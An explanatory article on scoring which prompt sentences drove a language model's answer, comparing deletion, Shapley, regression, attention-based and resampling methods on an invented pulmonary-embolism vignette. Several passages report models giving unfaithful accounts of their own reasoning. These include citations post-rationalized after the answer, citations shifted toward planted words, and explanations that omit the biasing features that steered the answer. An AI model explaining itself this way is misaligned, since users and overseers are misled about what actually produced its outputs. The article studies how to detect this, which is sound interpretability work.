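# Validating context attribution scores against human relevance judgements

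## What does a context attribution score claim to measure?

A language model responds to a prompt, which may contain documents, instructions and a question, by writing one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one. Context attribution is the attempt to trace the response back to the parts of the prompt that led to it. An attribution method gives each part a numerical context attribution score. A high score is a claim that the model would have been less likely to produce the response without that part.

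Medicine supplies many of the cases in which researchers try this out, because doctors have firm views about which details of a case matter. The following vignette (a short case description of the kind found in medical exams) is invented for illustration:

- S1: A 58-year-old woman has been suddenly breathless since this morning.
- S2: She took a long flight two days ago.
- S3: Her right calf is swollen and tender.
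- S4: She takes levothyroxine.
- S5: Her oxygen saturation is 89%.

The prompt then asks for the most likely diagnosis, and the model answers pulmonary embolism, a clot lodged in an artery of the lung. Such clots often form in the veins of the leg, and sitting still for hours makes them more likely, so a physician can quickly see how S2 and S3 fit with the breathlessness. Levothyroxine replaces thyroid hormone, usually in people whose thyroid gland makes too little of it. But the physician cannot see which of the five sentences influenced the model's answer.

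### From probability to score

Write the prompt as a context C, here the five sentences, followed by a question Q. Write the response R as a run of tokens r₁, r₂, …, rₙ. The response probability is the product of the probabilities that the model gives to these tokens in turn:

p(R | C, Q) = p(r₁ | C, Q) × p(r₂ | C, Q, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, Q, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Suppose a response has two tokens. If the model gives the first a probability of 0.9 and the second a probability of 0.5 given the first, the probability of the response is 0.45. Long responses have tiny probabilities even when the content is certain, because the probability is spread over many possible wordings. The absolute value therefore means little, so attribution methods measure how it changes when the context is changed.

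In *CONTEXTCITE*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) define a context attribution method as a function that takes the d parts of a context and returns d real numbers, each meant to express how important one part was for generating the response R. "Important" here means how much the response would change if the part were absent. The parts can be whole documents, paragraphs or single words, but Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly use sentences. A prompt sentence, meaning one sentence of the context, is also a convenient unit for comparing scores with human judgements, because a physician can say whether S3 matters, while it is much less clear what she should say about the word "right".

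Deletion methods usually hold the response fixed, because a new answer to the altered prompt might differ in wording for no interesting reason. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which the model samples a response once, and for every later calculation the experimenters feed it those same tokens and read off the probabilities. So each score applies to one model, one prompt and one response, whether or not the response is correct. If the model had answered "pneumonia", the scores would be about pneumonia, and the swollen calf might well count against it.

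A user can also ask about a single statement inside a longer response. The calculation then takes everything the model wrote before that statement as given. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that reads "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The sentence in the context that mentions the year of birth may get almost no credit for the age, because the model can work out the age from its own preceding sentence. The same could happen with a diagnosis at the end of a paragraph of reasoning that has already repeated the findings.

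The idea of contributing to a response is also ambiguous. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) distinguishes the contribution of a passage's text from the contribution of the knowledge that the text carries. Its example is a line of software documentation which correctly states that a command works in an older version of a programming library. A model that learned this in training will give the same answer with or without the line, so the line gets a low score, although it supports the answer and the model relied on the fact. A low score can therefore mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model had already learned its content in training. Trinh and colleagues want scores to measure the contribution of the knowledge. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accept scores that measure the contribution of the text, and list the low score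 of a supporting sentence among their method's unintuitive behaviours.

The ambiguity is smaller for a patient vignette. A model can't have learned in training that this woman's calf is swollen, unless the vignette is an old exam question that was in the training data. But if the prompt also contained the textbook sentence "long flights raise the risk of clots", removing it would have little effect on a capable model's answer, even if a physician judged it highly relevant.

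### Contributive and corroborative attribution

Suppose the model's response names the embolism but also includes the claim that the patient has an overactive thyroid. This claim is a misreading of S4, because doctors typically prescribe levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. S4 caused the claim even though it does not support it, since nothing else in the vignette concerns the thyroid or would have prompted the model to mention it.

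Contributive attribution identifies the sentences that caused the model's response, in this case S4. Corroborative attribution identifies the sentences that support the response, whether or not the model used them, and here it finds none. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar misreading to explain why they studied contributive attribution. If a search for support finds nothing, the user learns only that something is wrong, while a search for causes leads the user to the sentence the model misread.

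The two terms come from Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*. They noticed that two research communities used "attribution" for unrelated things. Citation researchers meant finding a source that supports a statement, while training data researchers meant finding the training examples that made a model produce it. They therefore defined contributive attribution for training data in terms of what the model would have produced if it had been trained without a given source. An appendix adds a version for prompts, based on what the model would have produced if the source had been missing from the context. This version takes far less computation because it doesn't require training a second model.

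Worledge and colleagues' tests for corroborative attribution compare a statement with the content of a source. A source corroborates a statement if it contains the statement word for word, if the statement is a fair paraphrase of something in it, or if the statement follows from it. These tests don't involve the model, so, as Worledge and colleagues point out, the same sources would corroborate the same output from another model. Contributive attributions can change with the model, because different sentences can lead two models to the same answer.

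These tests suit factual claims better than diagnoses. None of S1 to S5 states that the woman has a pulmonary embolism, and the diagnosis does not strictly follow even from all five together. Each one raises or lowers the probability of the diagnosis. In a medical case, "supports" therefore needs a looser meaning, based on how a trained person would weigh the evidence. This is one reason researchers get their labels from physicians instead of running an automatic check.

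A sentence can also support a response without the model having used it, which is the opposite of the thyroid case. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) studies this in systems that retrieve documents, answer a question and cite their sources. For example, someone asks for the capital of Germany, and the system answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The citation is correct, but the model may have known the answer from training and then cited whichever document agreed with it, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The output would look the same if the model had used the document. In their experiment, Wallat and colleagues estimated that up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

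That figure probably should not be applied to other systems. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. They took four consecutive words from a sentence the model had written, added them to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited for that sentence, and ran the prompt again. In one case the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and had cited an article about him. After the change it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the article about Ledger was still in the context. The citation moved to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of the sentences tested on three sets of questions drawn from Wikipedia, and for 3% on a fourth set drawn from the web. These rates are not directly comparable with the original figure,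 because Khan and Bhuyan counted every sentence, while the original test counted only those where the planted words reappeared in the new answer. Both experiments, however, found citations that tracked matching words more closely than the source of the answer.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model's output depended on. A set of scores is faithful to the extent that the sentences it ranks high are the ones whose presence affected the response.

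Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Researchers often measure it by the overlap between the explanation and human labels.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that the field was confusing plausibility with faithfulness, and that this was dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the program's actual reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, it may do more harm than no explanation, because it gives the prediction undeserved credibility. They also thought researchers should ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, not whether it is faithful, because every explanation simplifies and so will be wrong on some input. In their view, comparison with human labels can measure only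 plausibility.

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) still starts from their two definitions, but the vocabulary is not universal. Wallat and colleagues point out that some work on citations uses "answer faithfulness" for the extent to which a cited document supports a statement. This is corroboration, and a document can fully corroborate a statement even if the model ignored the document.

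### Why compare scores with expert judgement?

A model can name the right disease based on the wrong findings. Exam questions about clots often mention a long flight, so a model might answer "pulmonary embolism" whenever a question includes both breathlessness and a flight. It would be right about the woman in the vignette, but it might miss the same disease in a patient who had not travelled, and no one could have predicted that from its exam score.

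Evaluators of medical models have run into versions of this problem. *Performance Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, which tested models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, has a separate category for "reasoning error despite factual accuracy". *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that correct answers often had lower causal faithfulness than incorrect ones, meaning that the model's stated reasons had less to do with how it reached the correct answers. If that holds up, accuracy is a poor guide to whether a clinician should believe the model's explanation.

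*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* argues for asking models to explain their answers, because an explanation can help a physician understand and check a suggested diagnosis. But the explanation is more text from the same model, and it may leave out what influenced the answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues steered models' answers with biasing features in the prompt, which the models never mentioned in their explanations. A checklist can confirm that the stated reasoning is complete and medically correct, but not that it played any part in producing the answer. Testing that requires changing something and seeing whether the answer changes. Context attribution scores come from interventions on the prompt, so they appeal to a clinician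 who wants to know which findings the model used.

A natural next step is to show the scores to experts. A physician will be reassured if the model relied on the calf and the oxygen reading, but not if it relied on the levothyroxine. *MedPAIR* (Hao, Alhamoud and colleagues, 2025) measured this kind of agreement by having physician trainees label every sentence of a case for relevance and comparing the labels with attribution scores.

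An attribution score describes the model, whereas a relevance label describes the case. Two models might both answer "pulmonary embolism", one almost entirely because of the flight and the other because of the calf and the low oxygen. A method that works properly will rank the sentences differently for each model, but the physicians' labels stay the same, so they cannot fully match both rankings. For the model that relied on the flight, a poor match would accurately reflect its overreliance on that detail.

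Attribution scores and human relevance labels match even less well when the model answers incorrectly. Hao and colleagues define a highly relevant sentence as one that a person must consider in order to answer the question correctly, so the labels depend on the correct diagnosis, whereas the scores depend on the model's answer. If a model answers "pneumonia" to the vignette, its scores show which sentences led it to that answer, but the labels mark the sentences that should have led it to diagnose an embolism.

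## How does deleting sentences produce a score?

The methods are easiest to compare on a model whose behaviour is fully known. Suppose that the probability p of the answer "pulmonary embolism" in the invented vignette depends on the five sentences through a simple rule, stated in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability are log(p/(1−p)), with the natural logarithm. They are 0 when p is 0.5, and each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The rule is also invented:

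log-odds = −1 + 1 if S1 is present + 3 if S2 or S3 is present + 1 if S5 is present

This model needs only one of the two hints of a clot in the leg, the long flight (S2) or the swollen calf (S3). The levothyroxine (S4) does not affect the answer. With all five sentences in the prompt, the log-odds are 4, a probability of 0.98. No real model is this simple, but the rule makes it possible to check each score against what drove the answer.

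### Leave-one-out

The simplest method deletes one sentence, leaves the rest in place and measures the change. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, write the leave-one-out score of a sentence sᵢ as

score(sᵢ) = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without sᵢ, Q)

Scoring a context of d sentences by deleting one sentence at a time takes d + 1 forward passes. A forward pass is one run of the model over a text. One pass uses the whole context, and each of the others leaves out a different sentence.

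The vignette is easier to follow with log-odds than with log-probabilities. Removing S1 lowers the log-odds from 4 to 3, so S1 scores 1, and S5 scores 1 for the same reason. Removing S4 changes nothing. Removing S2 or S3 alone also changes nothing, because the other is still there. The scores for S1 to S5 are 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

But removing S2 and S3 together lowers the log-odds to 1 and the probability from 0.98 to 0.73, more than removing any other pair. Leave-one-out misses this effect because it deletes only one sentence at a time, so it gives the sentence about the swollen calf the same score as the one about the thyroid tablets.

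A physician would probably mark S3 as highly relevant, and under this rule the model does rely on the information in it, but a leave-one-out comparison would still record a disagreement between the physician and the model. Such redundancy is common in case descriptions, where a fever may appear once as a complaint and again as a temperature.

The choice between log-odds and log-probability affects the size of leave-one-out scores but not their ranking, since log-odds rise whenever log-probability does. On the log-probability scale, S1 scores only 0.03 because the model is nearly certain with or without it. For methods that average over many altered contexts, the choice can also change the ranking.

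### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who earned them jointly. For a prompt, the method starts with an empty context, adds the sentences one at a time in some order, and credits each sentence with the rise in log-odds when it is added. A sentence's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders.

S2 is added before S3 in half of all orders. In those orders S2 adds 3 points and S3 adds 0. The reverse happens in the other half, so S2 and S3 each average 1.5 points. S1 and S5 always add 1 point and S4 always adds 0, so the Shapley values for S1 to S5 are 1, 1.5, 1.5, 0 and 1.

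An equivalent formula runs over subsets. Write g(T) for the log-odds when the context contains only the sentences in the set T. Then

φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (d − |T| − 1)! / d! ] × [ g(T with sᵢ) − g(T) ]

where the sum covers every set T that does not contain sᵢ, and |T| is the number of sentences in it. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the sentences in T come before sᵢ.

Shapley values always add up to the difference between the full context and the empty one. Here that difference is 4 − (−1) = 5, and the five values add up to 5. The leave-one-out scores add up to only 2 because they don't include the 3 points that S2 and S3 supply between them.

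Leave-one-out and the Shapley value measure different things, so leave-one-out isn't simply a bad estimate of the Shapley value. Leave-one-out correctly shows that the answer would not have changed without S2. The Shapley value of 1.5 is an average over contexts that mostly lack several other sentences, and no user actually gave the model those contexts. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a single deletion from the full input from an average across subsets, and they choose the single deletion as their target. The average seems better for a comparison with physicians, because a physician who calls the calf relevant doesn't withdraw the label on learning about the flight.

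An exact calculation requires the model's output on every subset of sentences, which takes too much compute for long contexts. Five sentences have 32 subsets, but 98 sentences have about 3 × 10²⁹.

### ContextCite

ContextCite, introduced by Cohen-Wang and colleagues in 2024, tests a small random sample of the possible subsets of sentences instead of all of them, and fits a simple formula to the results. This formula, called a surrogate model, predicts what the language model would do if other sentences were missing. The method has four steps.

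1. For each of n trial runs, toss a coin for every sentence to decide whether it stays. The result is a mask v, a list of d ones and zeros in which 1 means "keep".
2. Give the language model the shortened context and read off f(v), the probability of the original response. Convert it to log-odds: y = log( f(v) / (1 − f(v)) ).
3. Fit a linear formula, ŷ = b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d, to the n pairs of masks and log-odds.
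4. Use the weight wⱼ as the score of sentence j.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the excluded sentences, though they note that a placeholder could replace them. They fit a linear formula to log-odds rather than probabilities because the formula can predict any number, while probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

The fit in step 3 uses LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. It chooses b and w to minimise

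(1/2n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − w·vᵢ)² + λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|

The squared term shrinks as the predictions get more accurate. The other term adds λ for each unit of weight, so a sentence keeps a weight above zero only if that weight lowers the squared term by more than it adds to the other. Most weights end up at exactly zero, which is what "sparse" means here. Cohen-Wang and colleagues set λ to 0.01 throughout.

The five sentences in the vignette have only 32 masks, so the formula can be fitted to all of them. Without the penalty, each weight is the average log-odds with the sentence minus the average log-odds without it. When S2 is present, the flight-or-calf term always contributes 3. When S2 is absent, the term contributes 3 only in the half of the masks that keep S3, so it averages 1.5. The weight of S2 is therefore 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. A penalty of 0.01 takes 0.04 off each nonzero weight.

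| | S1 breathless | S2 flight | S3 calf | S4 levothyroxine | S5 oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit, no penalty | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Linear fit, λ = 0.01 | 0.96 | 1.46 | 1.46 | 0 | 0.96 |

The linear fit matches the Shapley value in this example, but not in every example. If a sixth sentence carried the same hint about the leg, each of the three sentences with the hint would get a Shapley value of 1 but a score of 0.75 from the linear fit. The fit weights every subset equally, whereas the Shapley value gives more weight to subsets that are nearly empty or nearly full.

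Sensible weights do not guarantee that the formula is correct. The fitted intercept b is −0.25, so the formula predicts log-odds of 4.75 for the full vignette and 3.25 with only S2 missing. The true value is 4 in both cases. A sum of separate contributions cannot reproduce an "or" relationship between sentences. Cohen-Wang and colleagues name repeated information as a case in which their linear formula may fail.

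### Why 32 runs can serve for 98 sentences

One of their examples is a question about the weather in Antarctica, with a context of 98 sentences. They computed its scores from 32 masks. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 unknown weights from 32 measurements, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit the measurements perfectly.

The problem can still be solved by assuming that only a few sentences matter. Each sentence is present in some of the 32 runs and absent from others, and because the masks are random, these patterns rarely resemble one another. If two sentences drive the response, the log-odds will vary with their two patterns, and LASSO searches for a small set of patterns that explains the variation. In the Antarctica example, the measured log-odds fall into four clusters, one for each combination of two influential sentences being present or absent. The effect of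 removing both was about the sum of their separate effects, so this was an easy case for a linear formula.

A known result on sparse regression gives the number of masks needed as O(k log d), where k is the number of sentences that matter and d is the total. The number of masks grows in proportion to k but only slowly with d, since going from 98 sentences to 196 raises log d by about 15%. This explains why a small number of masks can be enough, but the result leaves out a constant factor, so the evidence for 32 in particular comes from experiments.

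To check that k is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time from news articles and Wikipedia pages, and called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the probability of a statement by a factor of at least 2. Few sentences passed, but this check is a form of leave-one-out, so it will undercount sentences that can substitute for each other. It would find no relevant sentences in the vignette. A short clinical case, where the writer had a reason to include most of the details, may also be less sparse than a Wikipedia page.

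### Two tests that need no human labels

We can test which of two sets of scores for the same response better describes the effects of deletion, without asking anyone which sentences should matter. Both of the usual tests appear in the ContextCite paper, and Trinh and colleagues still listed them as the existing tests in 2026.

The top-k log-probability drop deletes the k highest-scoring sentences together and measures how far the log-probability of the response falls:

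top-k drop = log p(R | C, Q) − log p(R | C without the top k, Q)

A larger drop means the method picked sentences that mattered more. For k = 2, leave-one-out would select S1 and S5 in the vignette. Deleting them lowers the probability from 0.98 to 0.88, a drop of 0.11 in log-probability. The Shapley values would select S2 and S3, and deleting those causes a drop of 0.30. At k = 1, leave-one-out scores higher, because deleting S1 causes a drop of 0.03 while deleting S2 alone causes none. No method can beat leave-one-out at k = 1, since it tries deleting each sentence on its own.

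The linear datamodeling score, or LDS, tests all the scores and not only the top few. The experimenters draw m random masks v₁, …, v_m and record the actual probability f(v) of the response under each. They also compute a predicted effect for each mask by adding up the scores of the sentences it keeps. The LDS is the Spearman rank correlation ρ between the two lists, which is 1 if they put the masks in exactly the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated:

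LDS = ρ( {f(v₁), …, f(v_m)}, {score·v₁, …, score·v_m} )

Over all 32 masks of the vignette, the LDS is 0.59 for leave-one-out and 0.85 for the Shapley values. The Shapley values' LDS is below 1 because of the "or".

The LDS is also useful for a single prompt. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that a user leave a few masks out of the fit and check whether the scores predict the results for those masks. If they don't, the user has a reason to distrust the scores for that prompt. Studies that compare attribution scores with expert labels would be easier to interpret if they reported the LDS for every case.

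### How ContextCite did on the tests

In 2024, Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 random examples from each of three collections. TyDi QA contains questions about whole Wikipedia articles (166 sentences on average), Hotpot QA contains questions that require facts from more than one document (42 sentences), and CNN DailyMail contains news articles to be summarized (32 sentences). The responses came from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models released that year. The team split each response into sentences, scored the context separately for each sentence and averaged the results. They measured the top-k drop at k = 1, 3 and 5, and tried ContextCite with 32, 64, 128 and 256 masks.

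They compared it with four alternatives:

- Leave-one-out, as above.
- Attention. At each step, a language model computes weights that determine how much information it draws from each earlier token. The baseline averages these weights over the whole network and adds them up for each sentence.
- Gradient norm. The gradient measures how sensitive the response's probability is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token.
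- Semantic similarity. A separate, smaller model turns the context sentence and the response into vectors and measures how closely they point in the same direction. This method never consults the model that wrote the response.

With 32 masks, ContextCite matched or beat all four alternatives on both tests, and more masks improved it further. Attention came close to it on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini, so it is hard to rely on for a model that nobody has checked. ContextCite also did best on Mistral-7B and, in a smaller experiment with fewer alternatives, on Llama-3-70B. Its LDS was lower when the team scored single words instead of sentences. The team suggests that a statement may depend on many words at once, or that words depend on each other more strongly than sentences do.

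The team also tested Kernel SHAP, a standard way of estimating Shapley values from a sample of masks. It also fits a linear formula, but gives most weight to masks that keep almost all or almost none of the sentences. ContextCite produced larger top-k drops, especially with few masks. A likely reason is that random sampling rarely produces the masks that Kernel SHAP weights most heavily. Tossing a coin for each of 98 sentences keeps about 49 of them, and seldom fewer than 39 or more than 59.

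These results are good evidence that ContextCite predicts the effects of deletion, but weaker evidence that it is the best account of what the model used. Both tests define importance as the effect of deletion, and the LDS draws its masks the same way ContextCite draws its training data, so ContextCite had an advantage that attention and similarity did not. The tests also include no patient data. All three collections consist of encyclopaedia or news text, in which a response often restates one or two sentences of the context.

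### Making leave-one-out cheaper

ContextCite with 32 masks takes about 32 times as much compute as writing the response, although the runs can be done in parallel and the same runs can be used to score every statement in the response. Leave-one-out takes more compute than that on any context longer than 31 sentences. Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the compute leave-one-out needs for large models by using several shortcuts.

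Their caching shortcut works because these models process text from left to right. Deleting sentence 30 doesn't change the model's internal results for the first 29, so it can reuse them. This halves the work in theory, but in practice it made the calculation 1.6 times as fast, with almost no change to the scores.

Hierarchical attribution first scores whole paragraphs by deleting them, then scores the sentences in only the highest-scoring paragraphs, perhaps two out of ten. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' leave-one-out scores. With Llama 3.1 70B on HotpotQA, the correlation between the two was 0.97. They would differ sharply in the vignette, where a paragraph made up of S2 and S3 would score 3 but each sentence would score 0. The high correlation suggests that HotpotQA paragraphs seldom contain repeated information. Clinical notes, which can record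 the same finding several times, might well give a lower correlation.

In proxy modelling, a smaller model of the same family computes the scores for the large model's response. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter one, and even a 1-billion-parameter version reached 0.88. A safer variant uses the small model only to discard sentences, and the large model scores the rest. The ten sentences that the 8-billion-parameter model scored highest included 85% of the sentences with unusually high scores under the large model.

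The proxy result makes sense for HotpotQA, even though contributive attributions can differ between models. A HotpotQA answer usually depends on a few sentences that contain the necessary facts, and any competent model has to use them. The correlation also depends mostly on the few large scores rather than the many near-zero ones. In medicine, there is often more than one way to reach a diagnosis, so it would be risky to assume that a small model uses the same findings as a large one.

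Together, the shortcuts made leave-one-out more than 300 times as fast, so scoring a response took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write it. Liu and colleagues tested them on two collections of questions about Wikipedia text and one about scientific papers, with about 1,000 examples each. They computed exact leave-one-out scores with the large model and used a statistical outlier test to pick out the sentences that mattered most. They then measured how highly the faster methods ranked those sentences. At equal accuracy, the shortcuts needed orders of magnitude less computation than ContextCite.

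That comparison is less damaging to ContextCite than it seems, because it used leave-one-out as the reference, so any method that properly credited S2 and S3 would have scored lower. HotpotQA also includes human labels for the sentences needed to reach the answer. Measured against those labels, the fastest settings scored only 10% lower on the ranking measure than exact leave-one-out. Agreement with the human labels fell less than agreement with the large model's own scores, so an approximation can describe the model less accurately while losing little agreement with people.

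Liaw and colleagues use a more mathematical method to compute the same scores. They give each token a weight that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), and treat the model's output as a smooth function of these weights. Near the full prompt, this function can be written as a Taylor series, a sum of terms for the effects of changing single tokens, pairs of tokens, and so on. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, computes the single-token terms exactly. The method estimates the remaining terms from random directions, and directly measures the effects of the few tokens with the largest expected errors.

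If the higher terms shrink fast enough, a condition the paper calls stability, the method estimates all the leave-one-out values to within an error proportional to ε, using on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε model evaluations. This number does not depend on the length of the prompt. The paper also proves that no algorithm restricted to the same kind of evaluations can do better by more than a constant factor. For ε = 0.01 the expression comes to about 215 before the constant, so the method saves evaluations on prompts with thousands of tokens but not on a case report with twenty sentences. Even exact leave-one-out values would still give the swollen calf a score of 0. The experiments used Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Whether stability holds also depends on how the experimenters implement the fading.

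### Learning which attention to trust

Another way to save runs is to do them once and reuse the results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) returns to attention weights, which a model computes anyway while writing. A model has hundreds of attention heads, components that each produce a separate set of weights. Some heads put most of their weight on the passage the model is about to use, and others on seemingly unrelated text. Averaging across heads mixes the two, which may explain why average attention works for one model and fails for another.

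Their method, AT2, gives every head h a coefficient θ_h and scores a sentence s as

score(s) = Σ_h θ_h × a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention that head h pays to the sentence while the model writes the response. The coefficients come from deletion experiments. The team took 2,000 training examples, ran 32 random masks on each and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the resulting log-odds. That is about 64,000 forward passes, but only once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single forward pass.

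The team tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four collections of questions and news articles. On the top-5 drop and the LDS, it did about as well as a ContextCite-style fit with a substantial number of masks, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where average attention again did poorly. Training on examples from the task or from a general collection of instructions made little difference. This is encouraging for medicine, where large training sets are scarce, although none of the test collections was medical.

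AT2 can also score the sentences of a model's own written reasoning, and it performed similarly on a small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1. This could help with diagnoses reached only after a long chain of reasoning. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies nearly the same idea to images, using attention to predict how much the answer would change if the model could not attend to a given region.

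Using fewer forward passes is attractive when conversations are long. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces the outputs of AI agents back through many turns of dialogue. In that work, each ContextCite calculation took 64 forward passes over the conversation, while attention-based scores took one.

### Models that return only text

All of these methods need the probability of a fixed response, and some also need the attention weights or gradients. Companies that sell access to a model often return only its text. In that case, a method can delete sentences, let the model write a new response and measure how much it differs from the original. Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, built such a method as a baseline by adapting LIME, an older technique that also fits a linear formula to random deletions.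 It needed 1,000 queries per prompt in their experiments, because a prompt of about 15 sentences has more than 1,000 subsets.

Their own method, ESCI, avoids these queries by training a separate network to learn the link between prompts and responses. The network gives each prompt-response pair a number called its energy, which should be low if the two belong together. It learns to distinguish real responses by the model under study from false matches. Some false matches are answers by humans or other models, which teach the network the studied model's style. Others combine part of a prompt with part of an unrelated response, which teaches the network which sentences go together.

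The network then serves to train a small interpreter. For a chosen response sentence y, the interpreter selects prompt sentences so as to minimise

energy(selected, y) − energy(unselected, y) + a penalty on the number selected

A good selection of sentences fits y well, and the sentences left out fit y badly. Training the interpreter took 20,000 queries to the language model. The trained interpreter needs no more queries, so after 20 prompts it has used fewer in total than the LIME baseline.

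Rezaee and colleagues tested ESCI and other attribution methods by asking models to write short biographies from lists of facts. They then had the model write again, first from only the facts a method had selected and then from all the others. A separate program judged whether each new text still implied the original sentence. The faithfulness gap is the result for the selected facts minus the result for the others. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.108 with ESCI, 0.123 with leave-one-out, 0.131 with the text-only LIME baseline and 0.149 with a LIME variant that used probabilities. Random selection scored −0.244. ESCI therefore recovers most of what the methods that need more computation find, at least on this measure.

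When the researchers instead compared the old and new texts by similarity of meaning, or by the probability of the original sentence, simply matching words between facts and response beat ESCI by a wide margin (0.725 against 0.124 on the probability measure for Llama). They consider the judgement of implication the best standard, and object that tests based on token probabilities favour methods that optimise those probabilities. The objection is fair, but word matching won without optimising probabilities. The paper's claim that ESCI outperforms models' explanations of their own outputs holds only in part. On the implication measure, ESCI beat Llama's explanations (0.108 against 0.066) but lost to Gemma-2-9B's (0.228 against 0.289).

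Such scores might agree well with physicians' labels because both reflect which findings fit the diagnosis, whether or not the model used those findings. ESCI learns from observed text which prompt sentences and response sentences belong together, and the paper describes this as observational, not causal. In one check, the team gave the energy network pairs of prompt sentences, one that led to a response sentence and one that only shared its topic, and the network picked the right one 95.4% of the time. But another language model had written the pairs, and the wrong sentence was wrong because it did not logically entail the response, so the check tested whether the network could recognize sentences that support a response.

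## How does replacing or resampling a sentence produce a score?

Deleting the sentence about the swollen calf (S3) from the vignette left the log-odds at 4, because the long flight (S2) still suggested a clot. An experimenter can instead replace S3 with a sentence such as "Both of her calves look normal," which is evidence against a clot in the leg. If the invented rule also lowers the log-odds by 1 when the prompt says that both calves are normal, the replacement reduces the log-odds from 4 to 3. S3 then scores 1, compared with 0 under leave-one-out.

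Any single replacement is rather arbitrary, so resampling methods have a language model write several. Suppose it writes ten sentences to replace S3. Four restate the swelling and leave the log-odds unchanged. Six say that both calves are normal, and each changes the log-odds by 1. The average change is 0.6 over all ten, and 1.0 over the six that differ in meaning from the original.

The 0.6 reflects both how much the answer depends on the state of the calf and how often the language model happened to write the same finding again. If nine of the ten sentences had restated the swelling, the average would have been 0.1, even though the answer would have depended on the calf just as much. Averaging only over the replacements that differ in meaning from the original removes this effect.

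### Resampling a model's own reasoning

Both averages have counterparts in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025). The paper studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It scored the sentences of that reasoning, but not those of the prompt.

To score a sentence Sᵢ, they cut the reasoning off just before it and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation, called a rollout, starts with some new sentence Tᵢ in place of Sᵢ, carries on with new reasoning and ends in an answer. Another 100 rollouts start just after Sᵢ and so keep it. Write p(A′) for the distribution of final answers without Sᵢ, and p(A) for the distribution with it. Then

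resampling importance = D_KL[ p(A′) ‖ p(A) ]

counterfactual importance = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

where Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D_KL[ P ‖ Q ] = Σₐ P(a) log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The sum covers all possible answers a. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so it doesn't show whether a sentence made a particular answer more or less likely.

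If "pulmonary embolism" and "pneumonia" are the only possible answers, S3 has a resampling importance of 0.007 and a counterfactual importance of 0.017. Both are small because the model is nearly certain either way. They would also be hard to measure by sampling. About 98 of 100 sampled answers would be "pulmonary embolism" with the original sentence and about 95 with normal calves, and chance often produces a gap of that size. Reading the probability of a fixed response directly, as the deletion methods do, avoids this noise.

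Bogdan and colleagues used a small separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, and counted Tᵢ as different in meaning from Sᵢ if their cosine similarity was below 0.8. This threshold was the median for the pairs of original and resampled sentences in their data, so about half of all replacements counted as different by construction. With clinical text, the filter could discard the most informative replacements. For example, "Her right calf is swollen and tender" and "Her right calf is not swollen or tender" share nearly all their words, so the similarity model might put them close together. Checking directly for contradiction would be safer for case descriptions.

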